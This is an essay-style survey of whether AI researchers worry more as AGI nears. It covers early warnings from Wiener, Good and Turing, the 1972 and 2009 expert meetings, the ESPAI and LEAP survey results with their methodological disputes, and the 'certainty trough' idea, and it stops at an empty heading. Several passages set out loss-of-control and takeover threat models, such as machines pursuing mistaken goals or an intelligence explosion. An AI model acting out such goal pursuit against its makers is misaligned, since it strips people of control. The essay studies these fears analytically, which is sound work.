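# Whether and why AI capability researchers worry more as their goals get closer

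## What is meant by worry, by closeness and by capability researchers

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do what people do by thinking, such as recognising objects, using language, proving theorems and making plans. Researchers have worked on it since the 1940s, and for many the long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or beats people at most cognitive work. A few early figures warned that reaching this goal could end badly, but most of the field set the warning aside for about half a century. By 2026 some of the people building the most capable systems were repeating it. That November the reporter Madison Mills cited more than two dozen sources for the view that AI's power was growing faster than people's ability to control it (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026).

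"Worry", "closeness" and "AI researcher" can each mean several things. The claim that AI researchers worry more as they get closer to their goals can be true for some of these meanings and false for others.

### Capability researchers and safety researchers

A capability researcher works on making AI systems more capable, for example by designing neural networks, running large training runs or teaching models to write software. A safety researcher works on making the systems safe, for example by testing them for dangerous behaviour or by looking for ways to make them do what their developers intend, a problem known as alignment. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), employ both. The two jobs overlap, since training a model on human ratings of its answers makes it both better behaved and more useful. People also move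 between the two kinds of team.

The distinction between safety and capability researchers matters when someone counts a warning as evidence. Many safety researchers took up the work because they already believed AI was dangerous, so their warnings may be well informed but are little evidence of whether getting closer to the goal changes minds. Capability researchers have chosen to build AI, and their salary, shares and reputation usually depend on it. A warning from one of them is more likely to reflect a change of mind. It also seems to go against the researcher's interests, though not entirely, because describing AI as enormously powerful also advertises it.

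Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger is a safety researcher by job title, so his agreement is expert testimony about the danger but only weak evidence that capability researchers worry more as their goals get closer. The headline calls Coxon only a "researcher", so one would want to know what he worked on and what he believed when he joined before treating his resignation as such evidence.

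### Three things called worry

Estimated risk is the probability a person gives to a very bad outcome from AI. Felt worry is how much the prospect troubles them, regardless of the probability they give it. Public worry is what they say or sign in public.

A hypothetical researcher, Lena, trains language models at a frontier lab. In 2019 she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10 percent and seldom thought about it, because it seemed a problem for her grandchildren's time. By 2025 she has seen better methods for testing models and has lowered her estimate to 5 percent. But she now expects the matter to be settled within a few years, she has two small children, and she sleeps badly. She tells only her family, partly because she likes her team and partly because she hopes to have some influence from inside the lab. In 2026 she leaves and, in the same month, signs an open letter about the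 dangers. Anyone who had surveyed her probability estimates would have recorded falling worry, while her husband would have noticed it rising for years. A newspaper reader would have seen no sign of worry until the letter, which would have looked like a sudden change of mind.

All of these observers would be right about Lena, but each would need to know what the others had measured before correcting them. Surveys mostly measure estimated risk, while news stories mostly report public worry. Evidence about felt worry comes largely from researchers' own accounts, often given years later.

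### Two things called closeness

Nearness in time is how soon a researcher expects the field to reach its goal, a forecast researchers call a timeline. It depends on what the researcher believes, so someone who wrongly expects AGI next year still counts as near. Nearness to the work is how directly someone takes part in building the most capable systems.

An engineer training the newest model at a frontier lab in 2026 is probably close both to AGI in time and to the work of building it. A historian who expects AGI within two years is close only in time, while someone who trained the largest neural network of 1995 was close to the work but, by most forecasts of the day, decades away from AGI. To test the effect of time, a study has to follow opinion over the years, ideally in the same people. Testing the effect of the work requires comparing different people in the same year. Even if lab staff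 turned out to be calmer than outsiders, both groups could have grown more worried since 2015.

### Why success could be the danger

Most engineering accidents happen because something breaks. The outcomes that frighten AI researchers would come mostly from machines that work.

The central fear is loss of control. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a lasting account of the reasoning in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Machines that learn find strategies their designers did not foresee; the checkers programs of his day could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. Such machines also act faster than people can follow, so people may not learn what is going wrong in time to stop it. And the goal they pursue may differ from the one their makers intended. A bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable stock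 before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. A war machine trained on a game with badly chosen rules could sacrifice the nation's survival to win on points. Wiener wrote that people therefore need to be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...". A mistaken purpose does more harm in a better machine, because the machine pursues it more effectively and leaves less time to intervene.

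The extreme case is human extinction. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic argument to the statistician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The resulting systems could be dangerous without hating anyone. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the problem, warned that machines indifferent to people might have other uses for the scarce resources people need to live. Critics can object that each round of improvement might be harder than the last, so that the explosion fizzles, or that very able systems might not pursue goals of their own at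 all.

People could misuse an AI system even if it always obeyed and there were no intelligence explosion. A system that follows instructions perfectly will follow those of a criminal or a dictator, and the more capable it is, the more harm one person can do with it.

### Early warnings and a long calm

By 1951 Alan Turing, who laid the foundations of computer science, thought that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control (quoted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity*, 2012). In his 1956 autobiography, Wiener described his decision to turn from the "greatest secrecy" about the new developments to the "greatest publicity" (extracts reprinted in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine, 2017). In 1960 he wrote that as machines improved, the takeover that the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler had foreseen "comes nearer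 and nearer". He put no date on it, and would not even endorse his friends' guess that a machine would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years.

Good had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking and helped to run some of the first electronic computers. His 1965 paper was hopeful. It opened by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, and in it he guessed, correctly as far as today's systems go, that such a machine would rest on vast artificial neural networks. He added a condition that later writers tend to omit, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, found that Good later reversed himself. In a 1998 biographical note, written for an award ceremony but not read out there, Good suspected that the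 word "survival" in his opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make a machine takeover impossible to prevent.

Good's estimate of the risk rose sharply, but he still expressed almost no worry in public. Getting closer to the goal probably did not cause the rise, since he was 82 and had long since stopped building computers, and few researchers in 1998 thought the goal was near.

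The rest of the field was calmer, but not always because researchers thought the machines were safe. In June 1972 ten men, most of them AI researchers, met at Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social effects of their work. *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (Powell, 2023) reconstructs the meeting from archives. The participants listed dangers including loss of control over systems too complex to understand, tools for "political megalomaniacs", and cut-throat international competition. They then signed a conclusion that machine intelligence needed more time to develop, and made no commitments. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, said that it was too early to speculate. Powell considers that excuse disingenuous, since the group had just spent several days speculating. She attributes the delay partly to faith that AI would help to solve the problems it caused, and partly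 to money, because the organiser, Donald Michie of Edinburgh, knew that a government review was about to turn British funding away from work like his.

Michie also ran the earliest poll on the subject, questioning 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, Michie (1973) reported that about half of those who answered a question about the risk of an ultimate "takeover" by intelligent machines called it negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". He did not say how many had answered, and "substantial" is not a probability. Still, a good share of researchers apparently took the risk seriously when AI could do very little, which makes it harder to argue that researchers began to worry when AI began to succeed.

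The clearest record of the field's mainstream view before the recent advances comes from a 2008–09 panel on long-term AI futures. Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, convened the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun and Oren Etzioni. One subgroup discussed fears about the long run, another discussed nearer-term problems, and a third discussed ethics and law.

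*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), an interim report, described overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion and about large-scale loss of control. The long-term subgroup suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and why scientists felt comfortable. But it also wanted more research on verifying how complex systems behave, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" before anyone judged its likelihood. The panel found misuse more realistic. Its members discussed malicious software that could study a person for a long time and then act in secret, and they favoured preparing defences before any such attack occurred.

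The chairs, Horvitz and Selman, also gave a reason for the lack of urgency. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had gathered in 1975 to deal with gene splicing. Horvitz and Selman stressed that the biologists had faced a sudden new power, whereas AI researchers said they found their own progress "somewhat disappointing in its pace". Researchers were therefore comfortable in 2009 at least partly because progress was slow, and they might become less comfortable if it sped up.

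Selman, one of the chairs of the 2009 panel, reported a change in sentiment among "a good fraction" of AI researchers in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of undated slides that look back from "5 years later". He attributed the change mainly to progress in machine perception. After fifty years, systems were beginning to see and hear, which gave older techniques for planning and reasoning something to work on. Selman was well placed to judge, but this was his impression and not a count, and the change he described was more a sense that human-level AI was approaching than fear. The panel also led to the long-running study that Horvitz (2014) introduced in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*. But many researchers had not changed their views. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) observed that the people who said AI was not a problem tended to work in AI. One was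 Etzioni, a member of the 2009 panel, who spoke of a "Frankenstein complex".

### What might explain a rise in worry

There may be little to explain. Researchers' estimates of risk may have stayed about the same while public worry grew, and some results from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a repeated poll of researchers, suggest this. If so, their anonymous answers should stay flat even as headlines about worry become more common.

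Shorter timelines are the most straightforward cause. The risk of an AI catastrophe by 2040, for example, is the chance that sufficiently powerful AI exists by then multiplied by the conditional risk, the chance of catastrophe if it does. Moving a forecast from 2060 to 2030 raises the chance that such AI exists by 2040, and may raise the conditional risk by leaving less time to prepare. Worry should then depend on a person's forecast, whatever their job, and rise when the forecast shortens. The best-known possible example of this is the change of mind by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

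Researchers might instead be reacting to what the systems do. If so, people with access to the newest models should worry first, soon after seeing something disturbing, and they should worry less after several models in a row behave well.

Felt worry may also grow simply because an event is near. Many people dread an exam more the night before than a month earlier, without thinking they are any more likely to fail. If AI affects researchers in the same way, their felt worry should rise as the expected date approaches, even among those whose estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

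People who work in the field may worry more because they know more, or less because pay, pride and habit make the danger uncomfortable to think about. Either effect would make worry differ between people in the same year and change when someone changes jobs, but it wouldn't explain a general rise over time.

Researchers may also have had private doubts for years and voiced them only when it became safe or respectable to do so. Public worry would then come in bursts, after an open letter or a prominent resignation, with little change in private opinion beforehand.

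Finally, selection effects can shift a group's average worry without anyone changing their mind, because the average depends on who joins, who leaves and who answers the survey. If a lab's most worried staff left and spoke publicly about their concerns, average worry inside the lab would fall while the public heard more alarm.

Several of these causes can act at once. A single impressive model may shorten researchers' forecasts, misbehave in testing and give colleagues a reason to speak up. The most informative cases are those that separate the causes, such as a researcher whose fear grew while their forecast did not change, or one who became afraid only after leaving a lab.

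## What repeated surveys of AI researchers show

Finding out whether AI researchers have become more worried requires asking comparable groups the same question more than once. The longest-running attempt is the ESPAI survey, run in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Each round went to people who had recently published at leading AI conferences. Most of them are probably capability researchers, since most conference papers are about making systems work better, but few are likely to have worked on the largest models.

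### The survey from 2016 to 2023

For the first two waves, AI Impacts invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and offered each $50 to take part. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) compares the 2022 and 2023 answers with those from 2016.

The main question about timing concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance of HLMI by fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. The team fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The survey's forecast is the year when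 the average curve crosses 50 percent.

For the question about risk, respondents assumed that HLMI would exist at some point and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The percentage a respondent gave to the worst outcome is therefore conditional on HLMI existing. It is the only probability of disaster that respondents gave in all three waves.

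| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | above 15% | 17% | 15% |
| Conferences and journals covered | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Extremely bad outcome, median probability | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad outcome, mean probability | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it 10% or more | – | 48% | 38% |
| Extremely good outcome, median probability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
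| Share wanting more priority for safety research | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years closer. During that time, ChatGPT came out and two open letters on AI safety drew wide attention. The median probability respondents gave the worst outcome stayed at 5 percent, while the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent and the share who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell from 48 to 38 percent. With 559 people answering in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the ten-point fall in that share is too large to put down to chance. If a nearer goal makes researchers think disaster more likely, we would expect these estimates to have risen.

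On average, respondents moved probability away from both extremes and towards the milder outcomes in between, so they had not simply become more hopeful. The median can miss small changes because people prefer round numbers, and someone whose estimate has risen slightly may still answer 5 percent. But the fall in the mean suggests that any hidden change was downward. One possible reason estimates did not rise is that respondents had to assume HLMI would exist, so expecting it sooner would not directly raise their answers.

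Attitudes had changed more between 2016 and 2022, when the forecast date hardly moved. The median probability of an extremely good outcome halved, while that of an extremely bad outcome stayed the same. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose by 19 percentage points. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued, much as Wiener did, that an advanced AI will carry out a request to the letter even when the result is not what people wanted. Respondents in 2022 rated this problem as more important, more urgent and harder than respondents in 2016 had.

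Someone who believes that researchers worry more as HLMI gets closer could reply that it also got closer between 2016 and 2022, because time passed. Grace (2022) made this point about the forecasts in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* HLMI was forecast to be 45 years away in the 2016 survey, 37 years away in the 2022 survey and 24 years away in the 2023 survey. But on this reading, attitudes changed markedly when HLMI came eight years closer and barely changed when it came another thirteen years closer.

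Much of the rise in researchers' support for prioritising AI safety may have happened by 2019, three years before ChatGPT. That year, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 NeurIPS and ICML authors, 17 percent of those they contacted, including some who had answered in 2016. In *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they report that 68 percent wanted more priority for AI safety, up from 47 percent in 2016. They accept that some of the difference may come from their updated definition of AI safety, which included making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", an aim few would oppose. However, AI Impacts also got 68 percent in 2022 with a narrower wording about minimising the risks of AI.

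The 2019 respondents were less worried about catastrophe than those before or after them. Their median probability for an extremely bad outcome was 2 percent, according to Grace and colleagues. Since 2016, support for safety research had risen while estimated risk had fallen, so neither should be used as a stand-in for the other. A researcher may want more safety work because the field has become useful enough to need it, much as a growing airline needs more mechanics.

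Respondents said how much priority safety research should have compared with what it currently had, and the field was larger in 2023 than in 2016. Someone who wanted more in 2023 was therefore asking for a higher level than someone who gave the same answer in 2016. The level of priority respondents wanted could have kept rising even as the share who wanted more leveled off near 70 percent, though the answers don't show by how much.

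The full title of AI Impacts' 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes the respondents' view as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The word "sooner" suggests that forecasts have continued to shorten, but "unsafe" would have fit the earlier waves just as well, so the title isn't evidence that estimated risk has risen.

### How firm the dates are

The puzzle depends on the forecast really having moved closer, but the forecast dates vary with how the question is asked. In 2023, two groups of respondents differed only in the form of the question they answered. Those who named years for fixed probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away.

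A second question produced an even larger gap. Some respondents forecast when machines would be able to take over every occupation, which sounds much like being able to do every task. The 2023 forecast for this "full automation of labor" was 2116, about 70 years after the forecast for HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why. Respondents may have thought of the two as different events, or the four questions just before, about particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, may have influenced their answers.

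*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that turning individual answers into one date requires judgement, both in fitting curves to the answers and in combining those curves. Even small changes can move the date. Grace first reported the 2022 forecast as 2059, but it became 2060 after what the preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes as small changes to code and data cleaning. The one-year difference between the 2016 and 2022 forecasts is therefore not meaningful.

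The shift toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is better supported than either date itself. The forecast for full automation also moved, from 2164 to 2116, and the shifts for both HLMI and full automation were statistically significant among respondents who answered with years. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts for HLMI, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

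Forecasts over the longer period are mixed. Of 18 tasks that researchers considered in 2016, such as folding laundry or writing a bestseller, respondents in later waves expected 15 to be achieved later than the 2016 respondents had. The forecast for full automation also moved later, from 2136 in 2016 to 2164 in 2022, before moving earlier in 2023. Most respondents in every wave said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, but until 2023 this perceived acceleration did little to bring their forecasts forward.

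### Disputes over the wording

When the 2023 results came out, newspapers reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported objections from some researchers. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined to take part after reading the questions. He said that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and he disliked having to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it. He complained that respondents had to speculate about extinction without being told how it would happen.

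These objections cast more doubt on the size of the numbers than on their trend. Leading questions may well inflate the 5 percent, but AI Impacts kept the questions almost identical from wave to wave, so any inflation should be about the same each time. Sceptics who doubt that HLMI will ever arrive can still answer questions that assume it exists, by saying what would follow if it did. Headlines are misleading when they report these answers without that condition.

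AI Impacts also deliberately varied the wording. Near the end of the 2023 survey, each respondent received one of three further questions. The simplest was about the chance that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or cause its "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5 percent. Another narrowed the cause to people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10 percent. The third, new that year, kept the broad cause but added a limit of 100 years, and the median was 5 percent. In *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the survey, Grace (2025) considers the finding of at least 5 percent robust because four differently worded questions all led to it.

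The same numbers contain an inconsistency that favours the critics. Extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI cannot be more probable than extinction or disempowerment through AI of any kind. Yet the group that considered only loss of control gave the higher median, 10 percent against 5. The team had divided respondents at random, so the most likely explanation is that naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

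Mentioning extinction directly also seems to have had an effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that the mean answer to the plainest question was 16.2 percent, well above the 9 percent that respondents gave to an "extremely bad" outcome when they divided 100 percent among five possibilities. One would expect the "extremely bad" outcome to get the higher number, because it is, if anything, the wider category, and respondents estimated it on the assumption that HLMI exists. The medians agree, but people who give large answers evidently give larger ones when the question is about extinction and they don't have to divide 100 percent among several outcomes.

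People who write "5 percent" may also not mean a chance that large. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates gave estimates of extinction risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. If AI researchers are as suggestible, the survey is a poor guide to how likely they think disaster is. Grace doubts this. Many respondents gave 10 percent or much more, which is hard to explain as a clumsy way of writing a tiny number, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest. She concedes that respondents' forecasts are often inconsistent, and that it is unclear what they picture when they read "extremely bad". Some wrote in dangers short of extinction.

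The mean answer fell in October 2023, even though respondents had just lived through a year of public argument about extinction. Suggestibility should have pushed their answers up, because the argument might have made such outcomes easier to imagine.

### Who answered and who did not

About 85 percent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the survey would overstate worry in the field. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she does not usually do extra work for strangers who email her. She suspected that the respondents would be junior people, or people "keen to have their voices heard". She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences.

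Grace replies that the invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that there would be questions about extinction. She also notes that about 95 percent of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the end, so few can have quit because of those questions. Her best argument is that respondents who said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had come up in conversation a few times at most gave the same 5 percent median as everyone else. Such people seem unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm. As for Mitchell's suspicion about junior people, Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on estimates of an extremely bad outcome.

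The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. But researchers can be optimistic about what AI will be able to do and still fear the consequences, so this would distort forecasts of dates more clearly than forecasts of risk. Among the groups AI Impacts could compare, people whose first degree was from Asia were less likely to respond, and their median estimates for extinction or disempowerment were higher. Women were also less likely to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad.

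Self-selection can greatly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of people who chose to attend a public event on the subject at Harvard. Before the event, their mean answer to a slightly altered version of the plainest extinction question was 50.5 percent. Most of the gap between them and AI researchers probably comes from who chose to attend. AI Impacts' vague invitation is at least a serious attempt to avoid this problem.

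Critics have also questioned the survey's funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for it, and AI Impacts has had support from organisations tied to effective altruism, a movement much concerned with the risk of extinction from AI. Grace replies that funding for such work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias. This reply does not settle whether the choice of topics reflects the funders' interests, but a wish to please them is an unlikely explanation for the fall in estimated risk in one wave.

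The more serious problem for the trend is early dropout in the 2022 survey, which Grace's reply leaves open because it deals mainly with 2023. Only 73 percent of respondents finished the 2022 survey, and of the 738 who took part, 559 answered the question about long-run outcomes. If the less worried respondents were more likely to leave early, the 2022 figures were too high and the fall in 2023 was partly due to dropout. In the extreme case, if none of the missing 179 would have given the worst outcome a probability of 10 percent or more, the true share who did in 2022 would have been about 36 percent, slightly below the 38 percent of 2023. Nothing suggests that those who left were so one-sided, but the fall in estimated risk is still less certain than the sample sizes alone would suggest, and "no clear change" is the safer reading.

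The broader sample in 2023 seems to have been less of a problem. More than half of that year's respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the only conferences earlier surveys covered, and their opinions were very similar to those of the full sample.

The people in the field also changed between surveys. Grace and colleagues report that the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their main area for five years, so at least half had entered it after the 2016 survey. If calm newcomers to a successful field had offset growing fear among veterans, senior researchers should have given higher estimates than junior ones in 2023, but their estimates were not much higher. However, a conference survey would miss researchers who became worried and then stopped publishing or moved to a company that does not publish its research.

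### The same people asked twice

Surveying the same people again rules out changes in membership as the reason answers differ. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does this with AI scientists, people from industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events. Its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the first wave, held in the summer of 2025. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

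Panelists estimated how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using a scale that the forecaster Nate Silver devised for comparing technologies. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a "technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9, and the rise of humans at level 10. Each panelist gave every level a probability, and the organisers used these to calculate that person's expected level.

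Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Fifteen percent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, 11 percent lowered it by more than one level, and 74 percent stayed within one level of their earlier forecast. The share of experts who thought a "technology of the century" was the most likely result rose from 38 to 53 percent.

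The same people came to expect modestly more from AI over nine months. This is weak evidence about fear, because the scale doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones. A technology could reach level 10 by curing most diseases or by ending human control of the world. The panelists also judged whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be good or bad, and 57.5 percent of the experts and 42 percent of the general public chose "somewhat" or "very" positive. The published results of the wave include no earlier answers to that question, so they can't show a trend.

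The panel's median forecast for AGI was 2050, on the condition that it arrives before 2100. The definition was narrower than that of HLMI, since it left out physical work, and it required AI to beat all but the best professionals at most of their tasks. Given that definition, the forecast looks cautious, because it is three years later than ESPAI's from 2023. The panel may also have underestimated short-term progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 an AI model would be able to complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey wave closed, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

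Such a lag matters for any test of whether researchers worry more as their goals get closer, because those who underestimate progress are closer than they believe, and this can affect their worry only once they notice. Opinion might stay level for years and then change quickly when a few results overtake the forecasts. A panel survey that returns to the same people every few months could catch such a change if it asked about danger in the same words each time.

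### Views on slowing down

A new survey reported in November 2026 suggested stronger unease. More than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Sandle took this as evidence that unease about the pace of AI was no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners.

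The closest figure from earlier years comes from the 2023 ESPAI, in which respondents chose the rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Five percent chose "much slower", 30 percent "somewhat slower", 27 percent the current speed, 23 percent "somewhat faster" and 16 percent "much faster". Slightly more respondents preferred faster progress than slower progress.

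The two questions are too different to show that support for slowing down rose from 35 percent to over half in three years. The 2023 question was about all AI progress, and "much slower" was the strongest answer available. The later question was about frontier AI, which is much narrower. A researcher who works on medical imaging can favour a halt to the largest models without wanting their own field to slow down at all. ESPAI respondents were also told to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear of falling behind a rival. Someone might support slower progress on those terms and still oppose stopping the leading labs in practice.

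Small changes in wording matter on this subject. In a University College London survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), four in ten researchers disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29 percent agreed. Someone could disagree with that statement and still favor fast development. The 2026 result is a reason to suspect that opinion has shifted since 2023, when the last comparable ESPAI figures on pace were collected, and events since then would make a shift unsurprising. Measuring a rise would require asking a similar sample the same question both times.

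### Which worry the surveys measure

ESPAI's questions on extinction and long-run outcomes measure researchers' risk estimates in private, which makes them a useful check on public worry. These anonymous estimates did not rise as well-known researchers signed warnings about extinction in 2023, although news readers could have concluded that the whole profession was alarmed. This fits the suggestion that public worry can grow while the typical estimate of risk stays the same.

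Views on safety research and the pace of development differ from worry because they concern what people want done. Someone can want more safety research because they are afraid, because a small danger is easy to guard against, or because unreliable products sell badly. The growth in support for safety research after 2016 is therefore evidence that the field's priorities changed, but only weak evidence that any of the three kinds of worry did.

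In 2023, ESPAI respondents also rated how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years. False information, such as faked videos, ranked highest, with 86 percent saying it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. For dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, the figure was 73 percent. These ratings come closer to measuring felt worry, but a person can judge that something deserves concern without feeling worried. Grace and colleagues add that the answers do not show whether respondents thought a development especially likely or especially harmful.

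The University College London team's survey came closest to asking about felt worry. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team asked over 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" The answers show what people worry about but not how much, since someone mildly bothered by deepfakes and someone terrified of them would give the same answer.

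LEAP's repeated question measures none of the three, because it is about the size of AI's effects. So no repeated survey measures how worried AI researchers feel. Lena, the hypothetical researcher who halved her estimate of the risk while sleeping worse and worse, would have helped lower ESPAI's average.

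## Whether those closest to the work worry more than those further away

The ESPAI surveys track opinion over time, but they pool conference authors who work at very different distances from the most capable systems. One may be training a frontier model while another trains a small network to spot diseased crops, so the surveys' averages can't show whether working closer to those systems makes people worry more. Long before frontier labs existed, sociologists studied how people's confidence in a technology varies with their distance from it, and concluded that confidence does not simply rise or fall as distance increases.

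### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance of nuclear missiles. Nobody had ever fired one in a nuclear war, so engineers had to infer its accuracy from test flights, and they knew how many assumptions this involved. People who were committed to the missiles but only used the engineers' figures had the most confidence in them. People outside the programme, or loyal to a rival one, were more doubtful. Uncertainty therefore falls and then rises with distance from the work, and MacKenzie called the low point the "certainty trough". *The Certainty Trough* (1998) contrasts this pattern with a common expectation that those closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it.

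Outsiders can be distrustful without knowing much. Barry Goldwater, the 1964 Republican presidential candidate, made doubts about missile accuracy a campaign issue. A reading group's notes on MacKenzie's work, *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007), cite this as a case of people using technical arguments to defend a political position.

Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent decades among physicists searching for gravitational waves, described a similar effect as "distance lends enchantment". In *Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans explain why the surest people are often scientists from neighbouring specialisms. Those at the centre of a dispute, perhaps a dozen people, keep hearing their colleagues' objections and are slow to make up their minds. Scientists just outside that group learn about the dispute from journals and conversations, which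 leave out most of the objections. Small doubts are also of little use to people who have to act on a result, such as those who must decide whether to fund cold-fusion research. In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins adds that distance can make a scientific claim look decisively wrong as easily as decisively right.

Applied to AI, these ideas suggest that the people who train the largest models will give hedged answers about whether the models work and are safe. Those who fund the models or build products on them will be the most confident that they do and are, while much of the public will distrust them. If Collins is right, the people at some distance from the work will include some who confidently predict disaster as well as confident enthusiasts.

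But both ideas are about certainty, and an uncertain person can be calm or frightened. An engineer who knows how often a model fails at simple tasks may doubt that it could take control of anything, while one who knows how little anyone can check about what the model has learned may doubt that it is safe. MacKenzie's engineers had only one kind of failure to think about, a missile that missed. With AI, the worst fears are about systems that work, so doubts about whether AI works can make someone less worried, and doubts about whether it is safe can make them more worried.

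It is also hard to tell makers from users. Myanna Lahsen found this with climate models, which scientists build at several sites. After observing and interviewing climate modellers, she concluded that they are sometimes worse than some users at spotting their own models' shortcomings. A frontier-lab researcher may work on one small part of a model that hundreds of colleagues helped to build, and use the finished model all day to write code. Such a researcher could be in the certainty trough despite working at the lab that built the model.

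### What researchers name when nobody prompts them

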